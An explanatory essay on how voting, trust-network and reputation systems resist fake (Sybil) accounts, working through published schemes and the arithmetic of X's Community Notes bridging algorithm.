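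Let σ be the share of Sybil accounts among all voters. In the worst case for safety, all of them vote for the change. For a majority of genuine voters to support it too, the change must win more than σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2 of all votes. Shahaf and colleagues therefore raise the usual threshold of one half by σ/2, the smallest increase that ensures safety.

With 100 genuine voters and 20 Sybil accounts, the Sybil share is one sixth, so the change needs more than 7/12 of the votes, or at least 71 out of 120. That requires 51 genuine votes, a majority, if all 20 Sybil accounts support the change, and 71 if they all oppose it. The operator therefore cannot force through a change that most genuine voters reject, but it can block one that 70 of them want.

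With 100 genuine voters, each further Sybil account raises the number of votes required by one:

| Sybil accounts | Share of all voters | Votes needed | Genuine votes needed if all Sybil accounts oppose the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 51 of 100 | 51 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 56 of 105 | 56 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 61 of 110 | 61 |
| 20 | 16.7% | 71 of 120 | 71 |
| 40 | 28.6% | 91 of 140 | 91 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 101 of 150 | 101 (impossible) |

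Once an operator's Sybil accounts make up a third of the voters, they can veto any change, even one that all genuine voters support. The rule remains safe only in the sense that no change can pass against the operator's wishes.

This does not contradict Conitzer, because the rule favours the status quo and so is not neutral. The rule is not Sybil-proof either, since an operator who prefers the status quo gains blocking power with every account. It limits the damage only while the real share of Sybil accounts is no higher than the assumed share. Suppose the threshold is still 7/12 but the operator has thirty accounts instead of twenty. A change now needs 76 of 130 votes, so the operator and 46 genuine voters can pass it against the wishes of the other 54.

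The platform therefore has to estimate the Sybil share. Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing a random sample of voters, judging from evidence such as a Facebook profile whether each is genuine, and adding a safety margin. This was more promising in 2019 than it is now, because a language model can keep up a convincing profile for months. The Sybil share in a sample of the whole community is also a poor guide to the share in any one vote, since an operator can use all its accounts in the same vote.

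Low turnout makes this worse. If only 40 of the 100 genuine voters take part, the same twenty Sybil accounts cast a third of the votes and have a veto. Sybil accounts can also force a change through. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three genuine voters and two Sybil accounts. All three genuine voters prefer the status quo, but only one votes, so the Sybil accounts win by two to one. The paper's remedy is to add imaginary votes for the status quo. Two such votes would defeat the change by three to two. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule offers a better trade-off between safety and liveness when any of the genuine voters may stay away, though the trade-off improves if those who vote are a random sample.

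Turnout on Community Notes can be very low, and a note may reach Helpful status with about ten ratings. If the rule only counted votes, an operator with twenty rater accounts could easily outnumber a note's genuine raters. No threshold could then both stop the fake accounts from passing a note by themselves and let the genuine raters pass one. Whether bridging does better depends on how it uses each account's past ratings, and neither Conitzer's model nor that of Shahaf and colleagues includes past ratings.

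### When extra votes cost money

The theorems concern the worst case. They show that a profitable attack exists if accounts are free, but accounts are not free, and an operator who would need thousands of them may not bother. Conitzer helped work out how much difference this makes.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that each voter's first vote is free and every further vote costs a fraction c of what the voter gains by winning. A rule is then false-name-proof if no extra vote raises the probability of winning by more than c.

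The most responsive rule with this property still chooses an option that gets all the votes. If both options have votes, it chooses the leader with probability 1/2 + c × (margin), up to a maximum of 1. With c = 0.15, an option that leads by three votes to two has a 65 percent chance of winning, and one that leads by five to one is certain to win. The outcome is random only when the margin is below 1/(2c), which here means three votes or fewer.

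Such narrow margins are rare in a large electorate, so the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If 501 voters are each equally likely to prefer either option and c is 0.1, the rule gives a different result from an honest majority vote about 4 percent of the time. Even a small cost therefore turns a rule little better than a coin toss into one that nearly always picks the majority's choice. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) extended the analysis to costs of any form.

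The result depends on each voter bearing the cost of their own extra votes. Suppose two options are tied at two votes each and c is again 0.15. If both supporters of one option cast an extra vote, its probability of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. A Telegram channel whose subscribers each opened one extra account would be a group of this kind. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that withstands such groups, but it is much weaker. With c = 0.1, an option with twice as many supporters as its rival wins only about 57 percent of the time in a large electorate, and adding more voters does not help.

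Designers of other systems face a similar trade-off. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) models web page ranking as a game between a ranker and a spammer, in which making the ranking more resistant to spam also makes it more distorted.

A single operator can also defeat the rule if it values the result highly enough. Wagman and Conitzer's guarantee holds only if c is no higher than the relative cost to any voter, so c must be set low enough for the voter with the most at stake or the cheapest accounts. Suppose an extra account costs ten cents, the average price of verifying a phone number for X, and one operator values the result at $100. Then c is 0.001, and the rule involves chance whenever the margin is below 500 votes. In the vote of 55 to 45, the majority would win with a probability of just 51 percent. An ordinary majority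 vote becomes false-name-proof only when an extra vote costs at least half of what winning is worth, which at ten cents per account means that no voter can value the result at more than twenty cents.

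## Guarantees that rest on trust links or a track record

A platform that cannot make extra accounts worthless can still try to limit the harm they do. A damage bound is a proved limit on that harm. It is weaker than Sybil-proofness, because the operator may still gain by adding accounts. Rules that treat all accounts alike offer little protection, so most damage bounds come from rules that give some accounts more influence than others. An account gains influence because honest users vouch for it or because its past ratings turned out well. The proofs assume that an operator cannot produce these vouches or track records in bulk.

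### Routes through a network of friends

An operator can open a thousand accounts and link them to one another in any pattern, but a link from an honest user to one of them, called an attack edge, needs that user's cooperation. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, describes two methods, SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit, that tie the number of Sybil accounts a network accepts to the number of attack edges. Both are meant for peer-to-peer networks without a central authority.

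Both send messages on walks through a network of friends, where each step goes from a user to one of that user's friends. In a well-connected network, a walk's position soon has almost no relation to where it began. A network of n users is fast mixing if this takes only about log n steps. A large group of Sybil accounts behind a few attack edges does not mix with the rest, because walks rarely cross from one side to the other.

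SybilGuard works in four steps:

1. Each user draws up a random table that pairs every incoming link with one outgoing link. A message that arrives from Anna might always leave towards Ben.
2. Each user sends out a key that identifies their account. It follows the tables for a number of steps of the order √n·log n.
3. The users along this route record the key.
4. A user who wants to check a stranger compares their two routes, and accepts the stranger if the routes cross and the stranger's key is on record at the crossing.

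Two honest routes of this length nearly always cross, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Sybil accounts do worse because the tables are fixed, so routes that use the same link in the same direction merge and never separate. However many Sybil accounts lie behind an attack edge, their routes all follow one path out of it and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each route can register only one key, so the number of Sybil accounts accepted per attack edge cannot exceed the length of a route. In a simulated network of a million honest users, that limit was nearly 2,000.

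SybilLimit reduces this to about ten. It replaces the long route with many short ones, each about log n steps long, and counts only the last link of each, which leaves Sybil accounts far fewer places to register their keys. Short routes are also less likely to reach Sybil accounts. If there are g attack edges, a route of w steps from a random honest user crosses one with probability at most gw/n. For ten steps, a million users and 10,000 attack edges, this bound is 10 percent.

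Each user sends out many routes, so some will still end under the attacker's control. The user therefore counts the strangers accepted through each route and rejects any who would push a route's count far above the average.

SybilLimit's guarantee holds if the honest users form a fast-mixing network and the number of attack edges (trust links between honest users and Sybil accounts) is small compared with n/log n, where n is the number of honest users. Yu and colleagues prove that nearly every honest user will then, with high probability, accept almost all the other honest users and at most about log n Sybil accounts per attack edge. To outnumber a million honest users, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. No method that relies on mixing can reduce the number of Sybil accounts accepted per attack edge below some constant, so SybilLimit is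 within a factor of log n of the best possible.

The bound is useful against an attacker with a huge number of accounts but does little against a small operator, who could get twenty accounts accepted through two attack edges.

### One vote per trust link

SumUp, a system for websites that rank content by votes, lets every account vote but limits how many of the votes it counts. It doesn't try to decide which accounts are real. In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this approach Sybil tolerance, and they call trying to identify the fake accounts Sybil detection.

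*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system based on max-flow, in which each trust link has a limited capacity. SumUp sends all the votes on an item through the links at the same time, so that the accounts behind one link can't each get a full score. Twenty accounts behind a link with a capacity of one can deliver only one vote between them.

The votes flow to a trusted account, the collector. If every pipe had a capacity of one, the collector could receive only as many votes as it had links. SumUp therefore widens the pipes nearby:

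1. The collector hands out tickets along its links. With six tickets and two links, it sends three along each.
2. Each recipient keeps one ticket and divides the rest among the links that lead further away, until none are left.
3. The capacity of a link is the number of tickets that passed along it plus one. Beyond the area that the tickets reach, every link has a capacity of one.

The number of tickets should roughly match the number of honest voters, which is unknown. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and keeps doubling them while the votes it collects exceed half the number of tickets.

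An attack edge outside the ticket area can carry only one bogus vote. The area is usually small because few people vote on any one item. On the news site Digg, 99 percent of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, which is about 1 percent of the number of active users. With C tickets, n users and randomly placed attack edges, the expected number of bogus votes per attack edge is 1 + O((C/n)·log C), which is close to one when C is much smaller than n.

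Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on real social networks, including one of 446,000 YouTube users. They added ten attackers with ten attack edges each, and SumUp let through on average no more than 100 bogus votes, or one per attack edge. It also counted more than 90 percent of the honest votes, as long as less than 1 percent of honest users voted. When they applied it to Digg's voting records, it flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious. They checked a sample of these by hand and judged that at least half showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

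The guarantee is much weaker if an attacker sits close to the collector and receives many of the tickets. To counter this, SumUp penalizes every link on a vote's path when the collector marks the vote as malicious. Penalized links may lose capacity, and SumUp removes those with too many penalties. A collector that acts for the whole site should mark votes as malicious only in objective cases, such as a corrupted file, and few disputed notes on Community Notes are that clear-cut.

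SumUp is not Sybil-proof either. An operator whom several people trust can open more accounts and cast extra votes through the capacity that an honest user, with only one vote, would leave unused.

### How well real networks fit the assumptions

Yu and colleagues checked the mixing assumption on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The largest network had nearly a million members, and walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps.

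*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a fourth method, SybilInfer, and found that all four in effect rank accounts by how well they connect to a trusted account, then apply a cutoff. On an artificial network of two tight communities with 256 members each, every method ranked the trusted account's own community first, but the rankings otherwise had little in common. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities, not designed to catch Sybil accounts, did about as well.

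These methods therefore have trouble when honest users form several communities. Viswanath and colleagues started with an artificial network of 512 honest users and about 3,900 links, then moved links until the network split into two halves with only five links between them. At each stage they attached 256 Sybil accounts through 40 attack edges. As the split deepened, the accuracy of all four methods fell almost to that of random guessing. This is to be expected, because by the end the Sybil accounts had eight times as many links to the honest users as the two honest halves had to each other.

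The same pattern appeared in eight real networks, including Facebook networks of students and a network of astrophysicists who had co-written papers. The stronger the community structure, the worse the methods did, with a correlation of −0.81. Eight is a small sample, and the networks had 514 to 14,845 members, far fewer than the ones Yu and colleagues tested. Still, the result fits the artificial case, where Viswanath and colleagues changed only the community structure and kept the number of links per user the same. They also found that an attacker who chooses where to place a few links does much better than one who places them at random, which is what earlier tests had assumed attackers do.

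This weakness would matter a great deal for Community Notes, because bridging depends on agreement between raters on different political sides. If contributors vouched mainly for people on their own side, a system that started from a trusted account on one side would treat honest raters on the other much like Sybil accounts.

The methods also assume that attack edges are scarce, which depends on how carefully people choose their friends. On some real networks, many fake accounts together had more links to honest users than there were fake accounts, which suggests that many people accept requests from strangers. A limit of one Sybil account per attack edge would then exclude none of them. In *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) simulated attacks of this kind on a real network and found that the methods defended poorly against them. However, they also identified a community-finding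 algorithm based on trust links that has proven guarantees against Sybil accounts.

SybilGuard and SybilLimit can also miss small groups of colluding accounts. In another of Viswanath and colleagues' tests, attackers with an average of 789 attack edges added up to 1,000 Sybil accounts. The two methods caught few of them because both allow more than one Sybil account per attack edge.

An attacker can get attack edges without persuading anyone by taking over honest users' accounts, along with their links. If each user has ten links and the attacker takes over one account in a thousand, the number of attack edges equals 1 percent of the number of users. If only 1 percent of users vote on an item, one bogus vote per attack edge matches their votes. Far fewer than 1 percent of contributors rate a typical note on Community Notes.

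X also lacks a suitable network, because following an account doesn't mean vouching for the person behind it. To use these methods, X would have to ask contributors to vouch for one another, and contributors would have to take the request seriously.

### A web of trust with money at stake

Users of the cryptocurrency Ğ1 vouch for one another. Ğ1 runs on Duniter, a system for currencies that pay every member a kind of basic income, so a fake member earns its owner money. A newcomer needs certificates from five members. Each member may certify at most 100 others, and the licence allows them to certify only people they know well enough. Every member must also be within five steps of at least 80 percent of the "referents", members who have given and received enough certificates to count as central.

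In *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, Isenmann (2025) estimates that a group of attackers could create at most about 20 billion fake members under these rules, in a network that had 2,590 members in April 2020. The limit is so high because fake members can certify more fake members, so each step away from the attackers can multiply the number of fake members almost a hundredfold. Reaching that limit would require every referent to have certified every attacker, which no group of people could realistically achieve.

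Isenmann also used the real network of 2020 to simulate a simple attack by 100,000 randomly chosen groups of five members. A typical group could create about 100 fake members, and a few groups could create about 1,500, which is more than half the size of the network. Neither number is a proven upper limit. Isenmann calls the simulated strategy inefficient, so a better one might create more fake members.

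However, the analysis leaves out Duniter's time limits, which let a member issue only one certificate every five days. At that rate, five attackers would need about 500 days to certify 100 fake members by themselves, although the fake members could speed this up by certifying others.

Stricter rules would also keep out honest people. The system cannot distinguish five attackers who admit fake members from five honest members who introduce their friends, so any limit on the attackers applies equally to the honest members. The distance rule already slows honest growth, because a group too far from the referents cannot admit anyone.

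### Influence that a rater has to earn

Trust links depend on what users knew about one another beforehand. A platform can instead judge accounts by what they do, but Sybil accounts can behave well until they have gained the platform's trust and then attack. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the influence limiter, which allows for this by preventing accounts from doing appreciably more harm than the good they have already done.

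It is designed for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what somebody will like. Suppose a system is predicting whether Maria will like a film.

1. The current prediction is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (she will dislike it) to 1 (she will like it).
2. A rater recommends the film. On its own this would raise the prediction to 0.7, but the limiter allows only as large a change as the rater's balance can cover.
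3. Maria watches the film and reports whether she liked it.
4. If the change brought the prediction closer to her answer, the rater's balance goes up by the improvement. If it made the prediction worse, the balance goes down.

New raters start with a balance of c/n, where n is the number of Sybil accounts the system should withstand and c is the total damage allowed. If c is 1 and n is 100, a newcomer can at first move the prediction only from 0.5 to 0.51. Each account's total harm can exceed its total help by at most c/n, so n accounts together can do net damage of at most c, summed over all items. This bound holds under only mild technical conditions on the attack, however few of the raters are honest.

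This protection also limits honest newcomers, because the system ignores most of what they say until they have built up a balance. At best, a rater's balance doubles each time they are right, so going from 0.01 to 1 takes about seven doublings. To withstand 10,000 accounts instead of 100, the system must start newcomers at 0.0001, from which they need about 13 doublings. The information lost per honest rater is therefore at most on the order of log(n/c).

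A better algorithm could not avoid this loss. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information of the order log(n/c) from every genuine rater. In their proof, Sybil accounts rate at random. With enough such accounts, some will look well informed for a while by luck, and the system cannot tell them from a real expert until it has seen many ratings. Until then, it must limit the expert's influence too. The loss grows without limit as n does, and a system that withstood any number of Sybil accounts would have to ignore its honest raters completely.

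The bound also counts only the immediate effect of a rating on a prediction and ignores any effect on later predictions. It limits only net damage across all items, so an account can gain influence by accurately rating items nobody cares about, then use it on the one item that matters to its operator. That may be acceptable for a film recommender, but it would be a poor tradeoff for a fact-checking system if the operator gained influence by rating notes on celebrity gossip and used it on a note about an election. Wagman and Conitzer's voting rule limits the effect of each extra vote on each decision, but it cannot give a rater more influence for a good record.

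An attacker may also earn some of this credit with little effort. If somebody posts a copy of a popular item, an attacker who rates the copy highly gets credit for predicting that people will like it, although earlier raters had already shown that people liked the original.

Christiano's 2016 paper *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a later protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user. An honest user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of interactions. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes.

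### DSybil and ten billion false votes

DSybil gets around the impossibility of withstanding unlimited Sybil accounts by assuming more about honest users. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues designed it for sites like Digg, where a given user, whom they call Alice, considers each item either good or bad. Other people can vote only to recommend an item, and DSybil keeps a separate record for Alice of how much she should trust each voter.

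Every account starts with zero trust. In each round DSybil picks one item for Alice:

1. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a set threshold, DSybil may recommend that item. If several items qualify, it can choose any of them. If none do, it picks an item at random.
2. If Alice finds the item bad, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If she finds it good and it was below the threshold, the voters who had no trust share a small fixed amount, and DSybil then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for the item.
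4. If she finds it good and it was already above the threshold, nothing changes.

The last rule stops Sybil accounts from gaining trust by voting for items that Alice would have received anyway. It can also keep honest voters from gaining trust this way, but Yu and colleagues prove that no other design does substantially better.

The bound depends on D, the number of honest voters with Alice's taste needed to cover most of the good items, for instance 60 percent. D tends to be small on real sites because a few enthusiasts vote on many items. If at most M Sybil accounts vote on any one item, the expected number of bad recommendations over Alice's whole time on the site is on the order of D·log M.

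Suppose that D is 5, half of all items are good and up to 1,000 honest users vote on an item. With 1,000 Sybil votes per item, the exact formula limits bad recommendations to about 430. With ten billion, the limit is 1,200, so ten million times as many Sybil votes raise it less than threefold. Those 1,200 bad recommendations matter much less to someone who reads twenty articles a day for years than to someone who leaves after a month.

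Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg, where an average article had 1,239 honest votes. Even with up to ten billion Sybil votes on each article, only about 12 percent of the recommendations were bad. The rate fell to about 4 percent for a user who had used DSybil for a month before the attack began, because that user had already learned whom to trust.

The number of Sybil votes per item still needs some limit. Yu and colleagues suggest making every voter's computer solve a one-minute puzzle each week once an item has too many votes. An attacker would then need about a million computers to cast ten billion votes.

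DSybil would still be hard to use for Community Notes. It keeps a separate trust record for each user, based on that user's taste, whereas X shows the same notes to everyone. With separate records, people on opposing sides could end up seeing different notes.

### Who decides which raters were right

Both the influence limiter and DSybil depend on honest feedback that the attacker cannot influence. In a recommender system, this feedback comes from the person who receives the recommendation. If the system recommends a film to Maria, she is the best authority on whether she liked it, and no number of Sybil accounts can change her answer.

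Nobody can rule with authority on whether a note is accurate. Readers can say whether a note persuaded them, but a well-written false note may do so too. Community Notes therefore uses the crowd's verdict as feedback when it updates contributors' rating scores.

Judging raters by a note's final status is circular, because their ratings help decide that status. If an operator's accounts push a note to the wrong status, those accounts get credit for being right, and honest raters who disagreed lose some of theirs. The proofs of Resnick and Sami and of Yu and colleagues would then no longer apply. As long as honest raters decide most notes, a record of agreement with the crowd is still useful, since an account that often disagrees is probably careless or hostile. But as the operator decides more notes, the record becomes less reliable, even though X would need it more.

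An outside standard would remove this circularity. For example, a platform could ask professional fact-checkers to assess a random sample of notes and judge raters only against those assessments. But the platform would then depend on the kind of authority that crowd fact-checking tries to avoid, and users who distrust professional fact-checkers would have reason to distrust raters approved this way.

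### A fixed limit on every account

A platform can get a weaker guarantee without trust links or feedback by limiting how far any one account can move a score. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) calls this property Lipschitz resilience. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to judge which should be recommended more often, uses the paper's approach to combine their judgements.

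An average does not have this property, because a rater can drag it a long way with one extreme rating. A median ignores how extreme a rating is, but with few raters a single new one can still shift it a lot. Allouah and colleagues therefore use a median with an extra pull towards zero. Imagine that a spring holds an item's score at zero while each rater pulls it towards their own rating, always with the same force. The score z settles where the forces balance, which is the value that minimises

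z²/(2L) + Σ|z − xᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the rating from rater i and L says how easily the spring stretches. One extra rater can add only one unit of force, which moves the score by at most L. It follows that k extra accounts can move it by at most kL. The full method also adjusts for the fact that some raters use a wider range of scores than others, and it limits each account's influence on that adjustment as well.

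The limit on each account's influence applies equally to honest raters. With L at 0.1, three people rating an item 1 can raise its score only to 0.3, and ten are needed to reach 1. This would be a serious problem for Community Notes, where a note can become Helpful with about ten ratings. If L were large enough for ten honest raters to decide a note's status, ten Sybil accounts could do the same for a note that nobody else had rated. The guarantee prevents one account from counting as many, but the platform still has to limit the number of accounts.

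The table compares the seven systems. In it, n is the number of honest users, except in the influence limiter's row, where n is the number of Sybil accounts.

| System | Main assumption | Bound | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | Honest users form one fast-mixing network with few attack edges | About √n·log n Sybil accounts per attack edge (nearly 2,000 in a network of a million) | No bound once attack edges exceed about 15,000 in that network |
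| SybilLimit | The same, but with room for more attack edges | About log n Sybil accounts per attack edge (about ten in the same network) | A few honest users are rejected or lack the proved protection |
| SumUp | Few attack edges, and none near the collector | About one bogus vote per attack edge on each item | Somebody must choose the collector, and some honest votes go uncounted |
| Duniter's web of trust | Members certify only people they know | About 20 billion fake members in the worst case; the 100 or so in the simulation are not a ceiling | Newcomers need five sponsors close enough to the referents |
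| Influence limiter | Honest feedback and at most n Sybil accounts | Total net damage of at most c, counting immediate effects only | Information of the order log(n/c) lost from each honest rater |
| DSybil | Honest feedback, and a few like-minded voters who cover most good items | About D·log M bad recommendations per user | Each user needs a separate trust record and time to build it |
| Lipschitz-resilient voting | Some other limit on the number of accounts | k accounts move a score by at most kL | Small groups of honest raters have little effect too |

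## What bridging measures, and why extra votes from one side count for little

Bridging uses past ratings to identify which raters tend to agree with each other. Approval counts for more when it comes from raters who usually disagree, because approval from raters who usually agree is weak evidence that a note is good. This method needs neither trust links nor an outside authority on which notes are accurate.

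Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use "bridging" more broadly, for any system that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, such as citizens' assemblies with impartial facilitators. For social media, they compare two ways to rank posts. Engagement-based ranking shows a user the posts that similar users liked, whatever dissimilar users thought of them. Bridging-based ranking puts posts that both political parties liked at the top and the most divisive ones at the bottom. Community Notes implements only bridging-based ranking. Its score measures whether opposed raters approve of a note, which may not improve their understanding of each other.

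### Four ways to count support

Suppose ten genuine raters split evenly over a note. Under majority rule, an operator needs one extra account to get it shown.

An early version of Birdwatch showed a note only if at least 84 percent of its ratings were helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter's team introduced the bridging algorithm, used a supermajority rule as its baseline. To push the evenly split note past 84 percent, the operator would need 22 accounts, for 27 helpful ratings out of 32. But a higher threshold also makes notes easier to block. If ten raters all found a note helpful, two hostile accounts could lower its helpful share to 83 percent by rating it unhelpful.

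A third option is to require support from each group, for instance a majority of Democrats and a majority of Republicans. Twenty extra accounts in one group then cannot make up for missing support in the other. But somebody has to define the groups and decide who belongs to each. One project that Wojcik and colleagues mention relied on Twitter users who had stated their party, and ranked people by whether members of both parties liked their tweets. Polis, a program that Taiwan has used for public consultations, instead infers the groups by clustering participants according to how they vote on one another's comments. It then shows how much support each comment has in each group.

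Community Notes also infers viewpoints from past votes, but it places each rater on a continuous scale instead of dividing raters into groups. Someone slightly to one side of the middle therefore counts as slightly partisan, whereas a quota would treat them the same as someone at the far end. The core of the algorithm sets no minimum number of supporters from each side.

### The model

The algorithm predicts how each rater will rate each note, on the usual scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

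predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

In symbols, r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ, where u stands for the rater and n for the note.

- **The global mean** reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- **The rater intercept** measures one rater's leniency. Somebody who rates nearly everything helpful has a high intercept, so their approval adds little to any particular note.
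- **The product of the viewpoint factors** is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. It grows with how far each is from the middle.
- **The note intercept** is the support that none of the other terms explains. It serves as the note's score.

This technique, matrix factorisation, comes from recommender systems and became well known through a competition to predict film ratings on Netflix. A film service uses all four terms to predict what a particular viewer will like. Community Notes scores each note by its intercept alone, so the score is the same for everyone.

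Nobody tells the algorithm which side a rater is on. It estimates every number in the model from the ratings alone, by minimising

Σ [(r − r̂)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)],

where r is the actual rating and the sum runs over all ratings. The first part grows when predictions are wrong. The rest are penalties on large values, which keep the algorithm from reading too much into a handful of ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, puts the size of the task at about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, or some 9 million numbers, which X estimates afresh every hour.

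The algorithm penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoint factors, so it attributes more of a note's support to shared viewpoint than it would if the penalties were equal, especially when the supporters are far from the middle.

To earn Helpful status, a note needs an intercept of at least about 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5. X also applies further safeguards.

In principle, each rater and note could have several viewpoint factors, one for each kind of disagreement, but X uses only one. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and members of X's team, explains that extra factors might pick up differences in writing style, tone or humour. The algorithm would then reward notes for bridging divides that have little to do with people's convictions.

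### Twenty helpful ratings, three results

If each rater's leniency and viewpoint factor are held fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings. The horizontal axis is the rater's viewpoint factor, and the vertical axis is what remains of the rating after subtracting the global mean and the rater's leniency. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint factor. Its height at zero is the note intercept, which is the support the model predicts from a rater exactly in the middle.

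Selvam and colleagues use 0.17 for both the global mean and the average rater's intercept. A helpful rating (1) from an average rater therefore leaves 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66 to explain, and a not helpful rating (0) leaves −0.34.

Suppose first that the penalties apply once for each of the note's ratings. If all raters have the same viewpoint factor x and all rate the note helpful, the slope s and the intercept b minimise

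(0.66 − sx − b)² + 0.03s² + 0.15b².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives s = 5xb and b = 0.66/(1.15 + 5x²).

- **All twenty raters at +0.4.** The intercept is 0.66/1.95, or about 0.34, and the note's viewpoint factor is 0.68. The note fails both conditions.
- **Ten raters at +0.4 and ten at −0.4.** Any slope that fitted one side better would fit the other side worse, so the best slope is zero. The intercept is 0.66/1.15, or about 0.57, and the note passes.
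- **All twenty raters at +0.2.** The intercept is 0.66/1.35, or about 0.49, and the viewpoint factor has the same value. The note passes, though it is close to the limit on the viewpoint factor.

All three notes have twenty helpful ratings and no opposition, so a majority or supermajority rule would show them all. Bridging withholds only the first. Selvam and colleagues write that a narrow coalition produces a low intercept however large it is, and the first note fits that claim. The third note also has no approval from the other side, but bridging still shows it. Its raters are so close to the middle that a slope explains little of their support, so most of it goes to the intercept. Bridging therefore withholds a note with one-sided support only when its raters lean strongly to that side.

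The limit on the viewpoint factor excludes some notes that would pass on their intercept alone. Since s = 5xb, a note with an intercept of 0.40 whose supporters all share the factor x has a viewpoint factor of 2x. If x is 0.25 or more, no note with such supporters can meet both the intercept threshold and the factor limit. If x is lower, the outcome depends on how strong the penalties are.

### How the number of ratings matters

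In this example, two thousand helpful ratings at +0.4 give the same intercept as twenty, because the penalties grow with the number of ratings. According to Selvam and colleagues, X's algorithm instead scales the penalties by the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset, so every note faces the same penalties, however many ratings it has.

Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on a note's intercept is about 8.97, which implies an average of about 60 ratings per note. The effect is as if every note began with nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, which the genuine ratings have to outweigh. For n helpful ratings from average raters who all have the factor x, the intercept becomes

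b = 0.66/(1 + 5x² + 8.97/n).

The last term shrinks as ratings accumulate. For an evenly balanced note the slope is still zero, so the 5x² term is also zero. The table compares the two ways of scaling the penalties.

| Helpful ratings | Intercept, penalties per rating | Intercept, X's scaling | Note's viewpoint factor, X's scaling | Meets both conditions under X's scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
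| 20 at +0.4 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.59 | No |
| 2,000 at +0.4 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.73 | No |
| 5 at +0.4 and 5 at −0.4 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| 10 at +0.4 and 10 at −0.4 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0 | Yes |
| 20 at +0.2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Only just |
| 200 at +0.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 | No |

Balanced support now also has to come from enough raters; ten average raters are too few and fourteen are enough. In practice, some notes become Helpful with about ten ratings. One reason is that support from stricter raters leaves more than 0.66 to explain. Another is that in November 2025 X added a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them.

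For raters at +0.4, extra ratings raise a note's intercept a little, but never above 0.66/1.8, or about 0.37. For more mildly one-sided raters, at +0.2, the note passes with 20 to 74 unanimous ratings and fails again from about 75, because by then its viewpoint factor has passed 0.5.

The volume requirement makes it harder for a few accounts to pass a note that nobody else has rated, but it also holds back many notes that probably deserve to appear. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes with the status Needs More Ratings that met the core model's main conditions except the one on the intercept. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

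### The case for resistance to Sybil accounts

The argument that bridging resists Sybil attacks has three premises: having many accounts does not help by itself, a note needs support from people with opposed viewpoints, and such support is hard to forge.

The table supports the claim about numbers, but it includes no raters who object to the note. Suppose ten genuine raters at −0.4 rate a note not helpful, and an operator responds with helpful ratings from average accounts at +0.4. The note would pass with eleven of these accounts under majority rule, or 53 under the old 84 percent rule. Under X's scaling, ten accounts give the note an intercept of 0.11, a hundred give it 0.21 and a thousand give it 0.23. Adding more accounts on the same side beyond that makes the line steeper but hardly raises the intercept.

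Laprevotte points out that an additional helpful rating can even lower the score. The note with ten supporters at +0.4 and ten opponents at −0.4 has a viewpoint factor of 0.80. For a strong partisan at +0.8, the model predicts 0.75 on the vertical axis. A helpful rating from an average rater at that position supplies only 0.66, so the note's intercept falls from 0.110 to 0.108. The drop is tiny, but it leaves an operator no reason to buy such an account.

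These calculations hold the raters' viewpoint factors fixed, whereas X re-estimates them every hour. Re-estimating them shouldn't help a bloc of accounts that always vote alike, since accounts with identical records get identical factors. Twenty accounts among 1.5 million raters are also too few to shift the viewpoint scale. An operator with a large share of all raters might be able to shift it, but the calculations don't cover that case.

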